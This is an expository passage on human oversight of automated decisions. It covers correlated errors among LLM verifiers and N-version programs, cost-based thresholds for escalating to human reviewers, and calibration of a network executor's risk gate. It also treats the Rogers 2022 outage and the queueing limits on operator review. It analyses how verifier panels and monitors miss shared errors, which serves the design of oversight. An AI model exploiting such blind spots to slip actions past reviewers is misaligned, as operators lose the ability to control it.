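Each of the 27 programs passed 200 random acceptance tests. In the million tests that followed, six never failed and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of those tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to misunderstandings that several programmers shared. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Keeping the teams apart did not prevent this. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Supporters of the voting approach criticized the study, and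 Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On 429 of a million tests, at least two of the 48 failed together. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 such tests would be expected. Many of the programs had the same geometrical error in two of the fifteen launch conditions.

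Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three, average failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed unusual mistakes very effectively but could not remove common ones.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. (The 60 percent in the example above is instead how often the second verifier fails when the first one does.) More accurate models had more errors in common.

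The closest match to the example is *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses. The models were right about 92 percent of the time, but any two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. When one was wrong, another was wrong too about 60 percent of the time.

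Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked product data.

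| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |

These figures describe how much independent information the votes contain. Hossain and colleagues warn that the figures do not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, and that three or four judges could not simply replace the ten.

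Buying verifiers from different suppliers may not help much. It helped in *SynthAVE*, where the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and Hossain and colleagues found almost none among leading models. They did find a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, but three of the leading models alone reached 93.3 percent. Small models could trigger a human gate on some errors that the leading models share, but they were wrong about a third of the time, so they would also raise many false alarms.

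The results in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* are more encouraging, with the errors of three leading models overlapping by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. This low overlap suggests that verifiers with detailed checklists may share fewer mistakes than judges giving an overall verdict, though how far it exceeds chance depends on how often each model erred. None of these studies used network verifiers. A load verifier and a service verifier could be much more independent than the models tested if they calculate different things from different data, but less independent if both read the same traffic counter.

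### How many errors disagreement catches

Split votes point towards errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and their shared answer was wrong in 9 percent of those cases. When they split, the majority was wrong 37 percent of the time. Sending every split vote to a person would have caught about 251 of the 280 errors, but the person would have had to review 68 percent of the items. The other 29 errors would have passed because all nine judges agreed. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be for a well-defined check of network capacity.

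The proportions were similar on an easier task. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven model judges marked answers to questions about images, and their majority verdict matched human annotators 96 percent of the time. The match rate was 99.1 percent when the judges were unanimous and 94.8 percent when they split. But they were unanimous on only 28 percent of conversations, so escalating every split would have sent nearly three quarters of the conversations to a person, even though the majority verdict was already correct for most of them.

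Disagreement can be useful even when majority voting performs poorly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so on about 14 percent the majority was wrong while at least one model was right. A majority vote discards those correct answers, but an operator who saw the disagreement would have a chance to use them.

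Asking one model the same question several times is a poor substitute for using separate verifiers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses data in which students put difficult science questions to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. The largest model gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of the questions, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. Repetition shows how consistently a model gives an answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right.

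### Measuring the errors behind agreement

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses agreement without assuming that it means accuracy. To predict which of two responses people would prefer, the researchers prompt one model five times, each time with five examples of judgements one person might have made, so that the model imitates five different annotators. The model's confidence is its average support for the winning response across the five prompts, so it falls when the imitated annotators disagree.

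They then compare these confidence values with human preferences on 500 labelled examples and choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate within a target. If a model's confidence falls below the cut-off, the case moves to a stronger model, from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. If GPT-4 is not confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. If new cases resemble the labelled ones, the method guarantees that its verdicts will meet the target with a probability that the user chooses, here 90 percent.

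Jung and colleagues aimed for 85 percent agreement with people on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The system gave a verdict on 63.2 percent of cases and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case. Accepting any verdict in which GPT-4's own confidence was above 85 percent met the target in only 0.1 percent of runs. The cases without a verdict were also harder for people, who agreed with one another 82 percent of the time on those and 90 percent on the rest.

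Simulated Annotators seems to depend less on imitating real people than its name suggests. On another dataset, the method cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. When Jung and colleagues labeled the examples at random, so that they reflected no real preferences, the gap still fell to 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking GPT-4 in several different ways.

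All five imitated annotators are the same model, so they share its blind spots. The method accounts for this by using labelled examples to measure how often the model is confidently wrong, and setting the cut-off accordingly. A telecom company could do the same with past intents whose results it knew. On the Chatbot Arena figures, the guarantee would then require leaving 37 percent of cases to a person. PRGA has a related safeguard. Even after unanimous approval, the executor commits only if an estimate of harm, fitted to earlier simulated outcomes, is within its limit.

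That safeguard can still fail if the live data are wrong. Suppose the planner proposes putting a cell to sleep while the traffic counter on a neighbouring cell is frozen at a low reading. The executor gives the proposal a low risk score. The load verifier finds spare capacity on the neighbouring cell, and the service verifier, which uses the same counter, predicts no problems. Since there is no disagreement, the system puts the cell to sleep without notifying the operator. Another verifier would help only if it used other data, such as reports of dropped calls.

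Finding such errors requires checks that do not depend on a disagreement. The company could have someone review a random sample of the sleeps that every verifier approved and check what happened to customers afterwards. If one in 200 of those sleeps did harm, a reviewer who checked 20 a night would come across one about every ten nights.

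## Setting the threshold for asking a human

Suppose that one in 200 cell sleeps of a certain kind does harm. Whether a human should check each one beforehand depends on the cost of the harm, the cost of refusing a safe sleep, and the cost of the check. Once a telecom operator has estimated all three, it can calculate the threshold for asking a human.

### Comparing expected costs

Say that an unsafe action costs 100, refusing a safe one costs 5, and a review costs 1. The unit does not matter, only the ratios. If p is the probability that an intent is unsafe, the average costs are:

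- 100p for committing it
- 5(1 − p) for rejecting it, since a refusal costs something only if the intent was safe
- 1 for asking a reviewer who is always right

Committing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.01, because 100p is then less than 1. Rejecting has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.80, because 5(1 − p) is then less than 1. If the reviewer is perfect, everything in between should go to review. The cell sleeps that do harm once in 200 times have a p of 0.005, so they should go ahead without review.

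Without a reviewer, the executor would commit below a p of about 0.048 and reject above it. At that threshold either choice costs 4.76, so a review saves 3.76, the most it can save at any p. A review that costs more than 4.76 is therefore never worth requesting. If operators are short of time and a review costs 3, the range of p that justifies a review shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.40.

The method comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a problem of statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Rejecting a character means leaving it undecided, which corresponds to escalation in PRGA, not to a PRGA rejection. In the simplest version, a wrong reading carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a smaller penalty, d. The machine rejects a character if the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds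 d. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. A telecom operator could in principle estimate its errors from escalation counts alone, but only if its probabilities were right.

The most valuable intents to send to a human reviewer are those whose probability of harm, p, is near 0.048, because an unsafe action here is twenty times as bad as a needless refusal. The software is least sure about intents with a p near 0.5, but with that much risk they are easy to refuse. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that reviewing the cases near 0.5 is the best use of a limited number of reviews if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the reviewer is perfect.

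### When the reviewer makes mistakes

If a reviewer approves 10 percent of unsafe intents and refuses 10 percent of safe ones, the expected loss from asking that reviewer is 1 + 0.1 × 100p + 0.1 × 5(1 − p), or 1.5 + 9.5p. Here p is the probability that an intent is unsafe, and the losses are 1 for asking, 100 for executing an unsafe intent and 5 for refusing a safe one. Asking has a lower expected loss than executing or refusing the intent without review only when p is between about 0.017 and 0.24.

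| Probability of harm | Commit | Reject | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| 0.015 | 1.50 | 4.93 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 0.30 | 30.00 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 4.35 |
| 0.90 | 90.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.05 |

The upper limit falls from 0.80 to 0.24, a much larger change than in the lower limit. When an intent has a 30 percent chance of doing harm, an automatic refusal prevents all of it, while a fallible reviewer lets a tenth through. Asking a person about a probably dangerous action can therefore make the system less safe, which is an argument for letting some of PRGA's refusals stand without review.

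Missing dangers narrows the range of intents a reviewer should see more than refusing safe ones does. A reviewer who misses a tenth of the dangers but never refuses a safe intent should see intents with p between 0.011 and 0.27. One who catches every danger but refuses a tenth of the safe intents should see those with p between 0.015 and 0.78, nearly the full range. If the reviewer misses about 40 percent of the dangers and refuses about 40 percent of the safe intents, asking isn't worthwhile at any value of p.

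### Learning to defer

A single error rate is still a simplification, because people are better at some cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced a method called learning to defer, which takes this into account. A model either decides a case or passes it to a person, and training minimises the loss of the two together:

total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (person's loss)]

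The model can either decide a case itself or send it to a person. Madras and colleagues prove that if the person's loss is the same on every case, this choice is equivalent to a reject option with a fixed penalty for each rejected case.

Their example is a model that looks for skin cancer and is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty for asking a human, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. In a network, the operator on duty might have reviewed hundreds of decisions to put a cell to sleep but hardly any changes to slice capacity. The same probability of harm could then justify asking the operator about putting a cell to sleep but not about changing a slice's capacity.

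In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train a system to defer to a person, using samples of that person's decisions. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for deferring. Training always raises the score of the correct answer, but raises the score for deferring only when the person got the case right. The system defers if the deferral score is the highest. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it learns to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the machine. That rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, so network control would need a version that weights them by severity.

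A manager who tracks only the accuracy of the whole system can miss a training failure that leaves the software contributing nothing. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares training methods on small photographs that real people had sorted into ten categories. One earlier method produced a system that sent every photograph to people. Their answers made the system about 95 percent accurate, but its own classifier was right at most 11.6 percent of the time, close to chance. Another method, which estimates the answer and the person's reliability separately, kept its classifier at about 89 percent accuracy.

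A person's accuracy can also change within a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.74 percent of healthy scans in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. The paper's system adjusts based on whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, and it did better than methods that ignore time in tests with simulated reviewers. However, it learns about the reviewer only from cases that it passed on and that someone later verified. A network operator's answers, especially refusals, are rarely verified.

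It may be better to ask the human for information than to hand over the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which the person and the machine each see one of two relevant facts. Each alone is right half the time, and no way of dividing the cases between them improves on that, but a predictor that combines both facts does. For the sleeping cell, the operator may know about a football match while the executor knows how full the neighbouring cells are. Asking the operator whether a crowd is expected, and then recalculating the risk, could work better than asking whether to let the cell sleep.

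The same reasoning applies to what the operator sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and the information that expert receives, with a penalty for each. Extra information is worth giving to an expert exactly when it reduces that expert's expected loss by more than its penalty. It can make an expert who would otherwise be a poor choice the best one.

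### From a score to a probability

These thresholds all apply to probabilities, but many systems produce other kinds of scores. PRGA's score of 0.29 for the cell sleep is a weighted sum, so it does not mean that 29 percent of such sleeps do harm. Its rejection limit of 0.80 matches the upper limit in the example above only by coincidence. A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that about 2 percent of intents scored at 0.02 turn out to be unsafe. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data.

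A useful score must be calibrated and must also separate safe intents from dangerous ones. A system that gave every intent the average probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell them apart. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with 16 AI systems that audited patient records. Each system gave a verdict and a stated confidence, and a threshold decided which verdicts went to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To qualify for a reliability target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6 percent. The researchers chose each threshold on one set of cases and tested it unchanged on another, which guards against a threshold that only suits the data used to pick it.

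PRGA adds a margin for error to its probabilities. Liu and colleagues first fit a model to simulated intents labeled safe or unsafe. They constrain the model so that staler data, more conflicts or busier equipment can never lower the estimated risk. They then sort a separate set of intents by action class and score range, count the unsafe ones in each group, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the unsafe rate. They set this limit so that it falls below the true rate in at most 5 percent of samples. If a score range gets a lower limit than the range beneath it, the executor uses the higher limit.

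An intent can commit only if the upper limit on its group's unsafe rate is within a budget of 0.20 for low-risk actions, 0.10 for medium-risk ones and 0.05 for high-risk ones. The limit depends heavily on sample size. If 4 of 100 medium-risk intents in a group were unsafe, the limit is about 0.089 and the group passes. If 1 of 25 was unsafe, the observed rate is still 4 percent, but the limit is about 0.176, so the group fails and the executor refuses the intent. A designer who followed the cost comparison might prefer to send such cases to a person, since a shortage of data doesn't show that an action is dangerous.

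Liu and colleagues chose the budgets to suit the range of limits in their simulation, not by comparing costs. For the energy-saving comparison, they selected a setting that tripled the budgets because it gave the best energy score while keeping unsafe actions under a cap of 5 percent of rounds. The other hand-set numbers had little effect on the simulated results. When the researchers re-routed recorded requests with random score weights and various thresholds, the share of intents that were unsafe but still committed was 0.7 percent at the median and 2.4 percent at the 95th percentile.

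Liu and colleagues also checked the limits on data they had not used to calculate them. In one score range of one action class, 16 of 100 intents were unsafe, a rate of 0.16 against a limit of 0.1316. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, a result at least this bad would occur about 24 percent of the time (p = 0.238), so the check does not show that the limit was wrong. It also does little to show that the limit was right, because a sample of 100 would produce a statistically significant warning only about one time in six if the true rate were 0.16. With many groups, some limits will also be too low by chance, and Liu and colleagues do not correct for this.

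The threshold is harder to set in a live network, because a telecom company learns the outcome only of actions that went ahead. If the executor refuses to put a cell to sleep, the company doesn't find out whether doing so would have caused harm. If the executor refuses everything above a certain score, the company gets no new data on those actions and cannot discover that its threshold is too strict. The simulation avoids this by labelling every candidate, including those the executor refused. A company could get some of the missing data from the human gate, by recording what happened after a human operator approved a doubtful intent.

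### Drift and rare events

Calibration estimates risk from past conditions. Suppose a cell has entered sleep mode safely on 300 nights, and then a hospital opens next door. The record still gives a low upper limit on the risk, and its length makes that limit look more trustworthy than it is.

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) distinguishes uncertainty caused by too few observations from uncertainty caused by conditions that have changed since the observations were made. A gate that acts only above a confidence threshold should become more accurate as the threshold rises. On film ratings split by date, a gate based on the number of past observations broke this pattern as often as one that abstained at random. Gates based on disagreement between models, or on how recent the data were, did better but still broke it once or twice. Doku also tested classifiers trained to spot exceptional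 cases. The probability that they ranked an exceptional case above an ordinary one fell from 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on new data, where 0.5 is chance.

A count of past observations has the same weakness for radio cells as for film ratings. A telecom operator can reduce this weakness by giving recent outcomes more weight and by discarding a cell's record when the cell's surroundings or software change. The operator can also compare each group's recent unsafe rate with the limit in use and escalate more of that group's intents if the rate exceeds the limit.

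Rare harm is a separate problem because there may never be enough data. To show with 95 percent confidence that an action does harm less than 1 percent of the time, an operator needs 299 harmless cases in a row. That is feasible for cell sleeps. Suppose instead that a failure would take down the whole network and cost 1,000,000 rather than 100. A perfect reviewer who costs 1 should then see every change with more than a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Showing that a change is safer than that would take about three million harmless repetitions, more than any company will make of the same change to its core network.

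### Fixed rules

For actions like these, a designer can use a fixed rule, such as always asking a person before a change that is irreversible or affects more than a certain number of cells. The rule doesn't require an estimate of p. The designer is in effect judging that the harm would be so large that no available data could show p is low enough to skip the review.

A fixed rule also prevents low risk on one factor from offsetting high risk on another, which a weighted score allows. Under PRGA's formula, a high-risk action with a one-second-old snapshot, no conflicts and equipment running at 20 percent of capacity scores 0.24 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.29. The medium-risk cell sleep with a ten-second-old snapshot gets the same score, because the high-risk action's fresher data offset its greater danger. PRGA's separate budget for high-risk actions may still stop that action, and its requirement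 for a rollback handle works as a fixed rule because no score can override it.

The case against fixed rules is that they are crude. A rule based on the number of cells would escalate a harmless label change on 500 cells but miss a harmful change to the one router they all depend on. Somebody has to think of each category in advance. People and planners can also get around a size limit by splitting a large change into small ones, unless the rule adds up related changes. Rules that call a person too often use up attention that a score might have directed better.

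A rule and a score can work together if the rule sets a minimum level of review for each type of change, and the score can raise that level but never lower it. In 2022, a Canadian telecom operator had a system in which the score could lower the level of review.

### The Rogers outage of July 2022

At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers deleted a filter from the configuration of the company's distribution routers, which pass traffic from customers' connections to the core of the network. The filter had limited the routing information that these routers sent to the core routers. Without it, they sent more than the core routers could process, and the core began to fail within two minutes. Rogers' mobile, home phone and internet services stopped across Canada, affecting more than 12 million customers. Many of them could not reach emergency services, and electronic payments failed. Service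 did not fully return until the next morning. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator, explains how the change got through.

Deleting the filter was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that had begun weeks earlier. Rogers used an algorithm to rate the risk of each change, and the rating determined how much review the change received. The algorithm rated the first change High and later ones Medium, then rated the sixth phase Low because it counted earlier successes in a change's favour. A Low rating meant the change needed no higher approval, additional scrutiny or laboratory test. The algorithm therefore served as an escalation threshold, although people, rather than an automated planner, planned and made the change.

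The inference from earlier success was wrong in several ways. Each phase made a different change to the network, so completing the first five showed little about the effect of removing this filter. Even if the phases had been alike, five successes would have been weak evidence. By the method PRGA uses for its limits, five successes and no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. The successes also didn't show how much damage a failure would do. Mobile and fixed-line traffic shared the core, so a fault there could stop every service at once. The first phase also had a High rating, so it presumably went through the additional checks. If those checks helped it succeed, its success was no reason to drop them.

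Past success can be good evidence when a company repeats the same change on similar equipment, such as installing one software update on a thousand identical radio units. Rogers' algorithm apparently did not distinguish this kind of repetition from a sequence of different steps. Xona Partners write that industry practice treats a change to this kind of routing filter as high risk and requires a laboratory test first, regardless of what happened in earlier phases.

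More review might not have been enough, because Rogers already audited configuration changes and the audit missed the error. A laboratory test would have had a better chance of catching it, provided the laboratory resembled the live network closely enough. The surest protection was a limit on how much routing information the core routers would accept. Rogers had not set such a limit, which Xona Partners say could have prevented the failure.

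The outage also shows why a rule about irreversible changes is hard to write. Rogers could not quickly restore the deleted filter, even though that looks like an easy fix, because its engineers reached the routers through a management network that depended on the failed core. Their own phones and internet connections depended on the core too. Rogers had to send staff to the equipment in person. It had also made several changes that night, and the engineers first suspected the wrong one. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. A rule based on reversibility therefore has to cover whether engineers could still undo a change after it caused a failure.

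Rogers has since put overload limits on its routers, built a separate management network, and given its response teams SIM cards from other companies. It is also splitting its core network so that mobile and fixed-line services each have their own, at a planned cost of $261 million.

Rogers also replaced the risk algorithm. The public version of the assessment leaves out most of the details, but the new algorithm has a "restricted" type of change that requires stricter audits and approval from senior technical staff. The July change would have belonged to that type and received a High rating, but this is weak evidence for the algorithm because Rogers designed it after that change had failed. Laboratory testing can now lower a change's rating. This is a better basis than the success of earlier phases because it tests the change itself. Xona Partners call the new algorithm complex, say that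 only use will show how well it works, and recommend that Rogers keep auditing it.

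## Automation throughput and the limits of human review

A rule that sends certain changes to human review works only if someone has time to review them. When cases arrive faster than operators can answer them, the backlog grows, and a case that needed an answer within minutes may wait for hours. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of how close a control room is to that point.

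### Operators as a queue

The *arrival rate* is the number of cases that reach the operator per hour, which is the number of decisions per hour multiplied by the escalation rate. The *review time* is how long the operator spends on an average case. Multiplying the two gives the *utilisation*, ρ, which is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. For one operator, the average wait before a review starts is:

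mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × review time

Suppose an executor makes a decision every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. This is about the pace of one set of PRGA simulations, in which Liu and colleagues ran 2,000 decision rounds in about 11 hours. Suppose also that each review takes five minutes, so one operator can handle 12 cases an hour. At PRGA's 5 percent escalation rate for energy saving, 9 cases would arrive each hour. The operator would be busy 75 percent of the time, and a case would wait 15 minutes on average before review.

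| Escalation rate | Cases per hour | Hours of review work per hour | Fewest operators who can keep up | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 minute |
| 3% | 5.4 | 0.45 | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 5% | 9.0 | 0.75 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 6% | 10.8 | 0.90 | 1 | 45 minutes |
| 8.1% | 14.6 | 1.22 | 2 | 3 minutes |
| 15.1% | 27.2 | 2.27 | 3 | 4 minutes |

The waits for two and three operators come from a longer formula for operators who share one queue. At 8.1 percent, a single operator would fall behind by about 2.6 cases every hour and have 21 unanswered cases after an eight-hour shift. Approving every action by hand would take 15 hours of work per hour, so the company would need at least 16 people.

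For an operator who is busy 75 percent of the time with five-minute reviews, one more case an hour would lengthen the average wait from 15 minutes to 25. If the caseload stayed the same but reviews took six minutes, the average wait would be 54 minutes. A cost comparison that sets the threshold one case at a time leaves out the delay each extra case causes for the ones behind it.

The formula applies when cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, the operator takes them in order without breaks, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average wait at 5 percent would halve to 7.5 minutes. If review times had a standard deviation of ten minutes, twice the exponential figure, the average wait would be 37.5 minutes. Even when all the conditions hold, about one case in six waits more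 than half an hour.

Random arrival is the least realistic assumption, because a storm or a frozen traffic counter can make dozens of intents doubtful at once. The usual flow leaves the operator time for only three extra cases an hour, so if a fault added 24 cases, clearing them would take about eight hours.

Reviewing urgent cases first shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for the others. If a fifth of the cases were urgent, such as commands to wake a cell, they would wait about 4 minutes and the rest about 18. The overall average would still be 15 minutes.

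Larger control rooms are more efficient because whichever operator is free takes the next case. If the network doubled and the company put two operators on one queue, each would still be busy 75 percent of the time, but the average wait would fall from 15 minutes to about 6. The number of operators still has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, unless the escalation rate falls. With ten times as many decisions, one operator could keep the same workload only if the rate fell from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

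### What the rival executors escalated

Liu and colleagues obtained the rates of 5.0, 8.1 and 15.1 percent by comparing PRGA with six simpler executors that they built from published designs. Shielded-Executor blocks an action if the affected equipment is already too busy, and Simplex-RTA blocks it if it predicts that the equipment will become too busy. Conflict-Only blocks an action if another active intent holds the same equipment. SHIELD-RIC-style filters actions by the estimated number of limits they would break. CAIF-style is the contract-checking design described earlier, and Commit-Rollback acts first and undoes the action if an objection follows.

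The researchers tried 68 settings in total on 300 random seeds, each generating its own simulated conditions. They kept the 42 settings that passed a statistical test for staying within a common cap of 5 percent of rounds with unsafe actions. From these, they chose the setting with the best service score for each executor and task, then ran it once on 300 new seeds. The energy score is synthetic, and the slice score is the percentage of service promises to slices that the network met.

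| Task | Executor | Service score | Unsafe rounds | Rounds with the proposed action carried out | Escalated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saving | Shielded-Executor | 3.86 | 0.97% | 44.3% | 0% |
| Energy saving | PRGA | 3.15 | 0.97% | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Energy saving | CAIF-style | 2.46 | 0.79% | 25.3% | 8.1% |
| Energy saving | Conflict-Only | 1.63 | 0.61% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Energy saving | Simplex-RTA | 1.13 | 0.23% | 14.4% | 0% |
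| Slice protection | Shielded-Executor | 85.59 | 0.00% | 0.0% | 15.1% |
| Slice protection | Simplex-RTA | 85.59 | 0.00% | 0.0% | 15.1% |
| Slice protection | Conflict-Only | 85.37 | 0.70% | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Slice protection | PRGA | 85.34 | 0.96% | 27.5% | 4.5% |
| Slice protection | CAIF-style | 85.29 | 0.86% | 22.1% | 7.0% |
| Slice protection | SHIELD-RIC-style | 85.14 | 0.62% | 19.4% | 15.1% |

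In energy saving, the shield used a very simple rule and scored higher than PRGA on all 300 seeds. At the chosen setting, the rule prevents a cell from being put to sleep if the load on the affected equipment is above 25 percent.

Liu and colleagues did not model the operator, so an escalated round earns no points. PRGA earned about 9.7 points per action carried out. Even if an operator had instantly approved every escalated case, and each had earned that average, PRGA's score would have risen only to about 3.63, still below the shield's 3.86. Counting the operator's time would make PRGA look worse than this estimate does.

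However, the simulation favours the shield. It labels actions unsafe with a probability that depends on load and action type, the same two inputs the shield's rule uses. It also omits the extra traffic that neighbouring cells take on when a cell goes to sleep, which is the danger PRGA's load verifier is designed to detect. The result is good evidence that a simple rule can beat a human gate when the rule covers the main source of danger, but weak evidence about networks where the danger depends on factors the rule leaves out.

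In slice protection, the two top scorers, the shield and Simplex-RTA, each carried out at most 158 proposed actions across 15.6 million rounds. The shield was set so cautiously that even a low-risk action required a load of zero. The two led PRGA by a quarter of a percentage point, so the planner's proposals were apparently of little use to begin with. Their 15.1 percent escalation rate mostly reflects how often the planner asks to escalate a service problem, rather than doubt, because they pass on a refused action only if it is such a request. With five-minute reviews, a telecom operator would still need three people per shift to answer these requests.

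### A competition with an attention budget

A 2021 competition for power-grid software limited how often an agent could call on a person. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the event, which attracted 100 participants. Most of its organisers worked for RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, or for research institutes.

Each agent ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in steps of five minutes. It could switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations, or change how much power the plants produced. A simulated opponent disconnected about one line a day for two to eight hours. The remaining lines then carried more power, and a line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, which could set off a cascade. The week ended early if any customers lost power.

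An agent that expected trouble could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. No person received these alarms. Marot and colleagues represented the operator by an attention budget:

- Sending an alarm costs 1 unit, and an agent with less than 1 unit cannot send one.
- The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day while the agent sends no alarms.
- The budget can never exceed 3 units.

An agent with a full budget could therefore send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours to send another. Process plants limit their alarm rates for a similar reason.

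The agent earned the full 100 alarm points for a week without a blackout, however many alarms it had sent. If there was a blackout, an alarm counted only if the agent had sent it between 10 and 60 minutes beforehand. An operator would have no time to study the problem if the alarm came later, and an earlier warning was too vague. The agent earned the most points, 100, for an alarm sent 35 minutes before the blackout, and lost a third of the points if it named the wrong area. It lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm.

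The formula printed in the paper makes the points fall in a straight line on either side of 35 minutes, so an alarm 20 minutes ahead earns 40. But the scores in the paper's results fit a gentler curve:

points = 100 × (1 − ((minutes of warning − 35) / 25)²)

The same alarm earns 64 under this formula. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, part of the simulation software, uses the same squared term. The final score weighted alarms at 30 percent and the cost of running the grid at 70 percent.

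| Entrant | Final score | Operation | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The top two entrants each completed 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. Xd_silly raised valid alarms before 5 of its 8 blackouts, and SupremaciaChina before 4 of its 8. Alarms made up less than a third of the final score's weighting but accounted for nearly two thirds of the gap between the two entrants.

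The winner searched ahead for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload and sent an alarm only if it found none. SupremaciaChina mostly reacted to overloads and disconnected lines, though it also had a trained model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate. It sent 0.78 alarms a day and the winner sent 0.63, both far below the 1.5 a day that the budget could sustain. But as with the queue, clusters caused shortages. SupremaciaChina had less than one unit left, and so could not send an alarm, 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the winner.

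In one January week, SupremaciaChina sent the last alarm its budget allowed 75 minutes before its blackout, which was too early to count. Xd_silly got past the same difficulty with four actions and kept the grid running until about an hour and a half before the end of the week. It had enough budget left to send a valid alarm 20 minutes before it failed.

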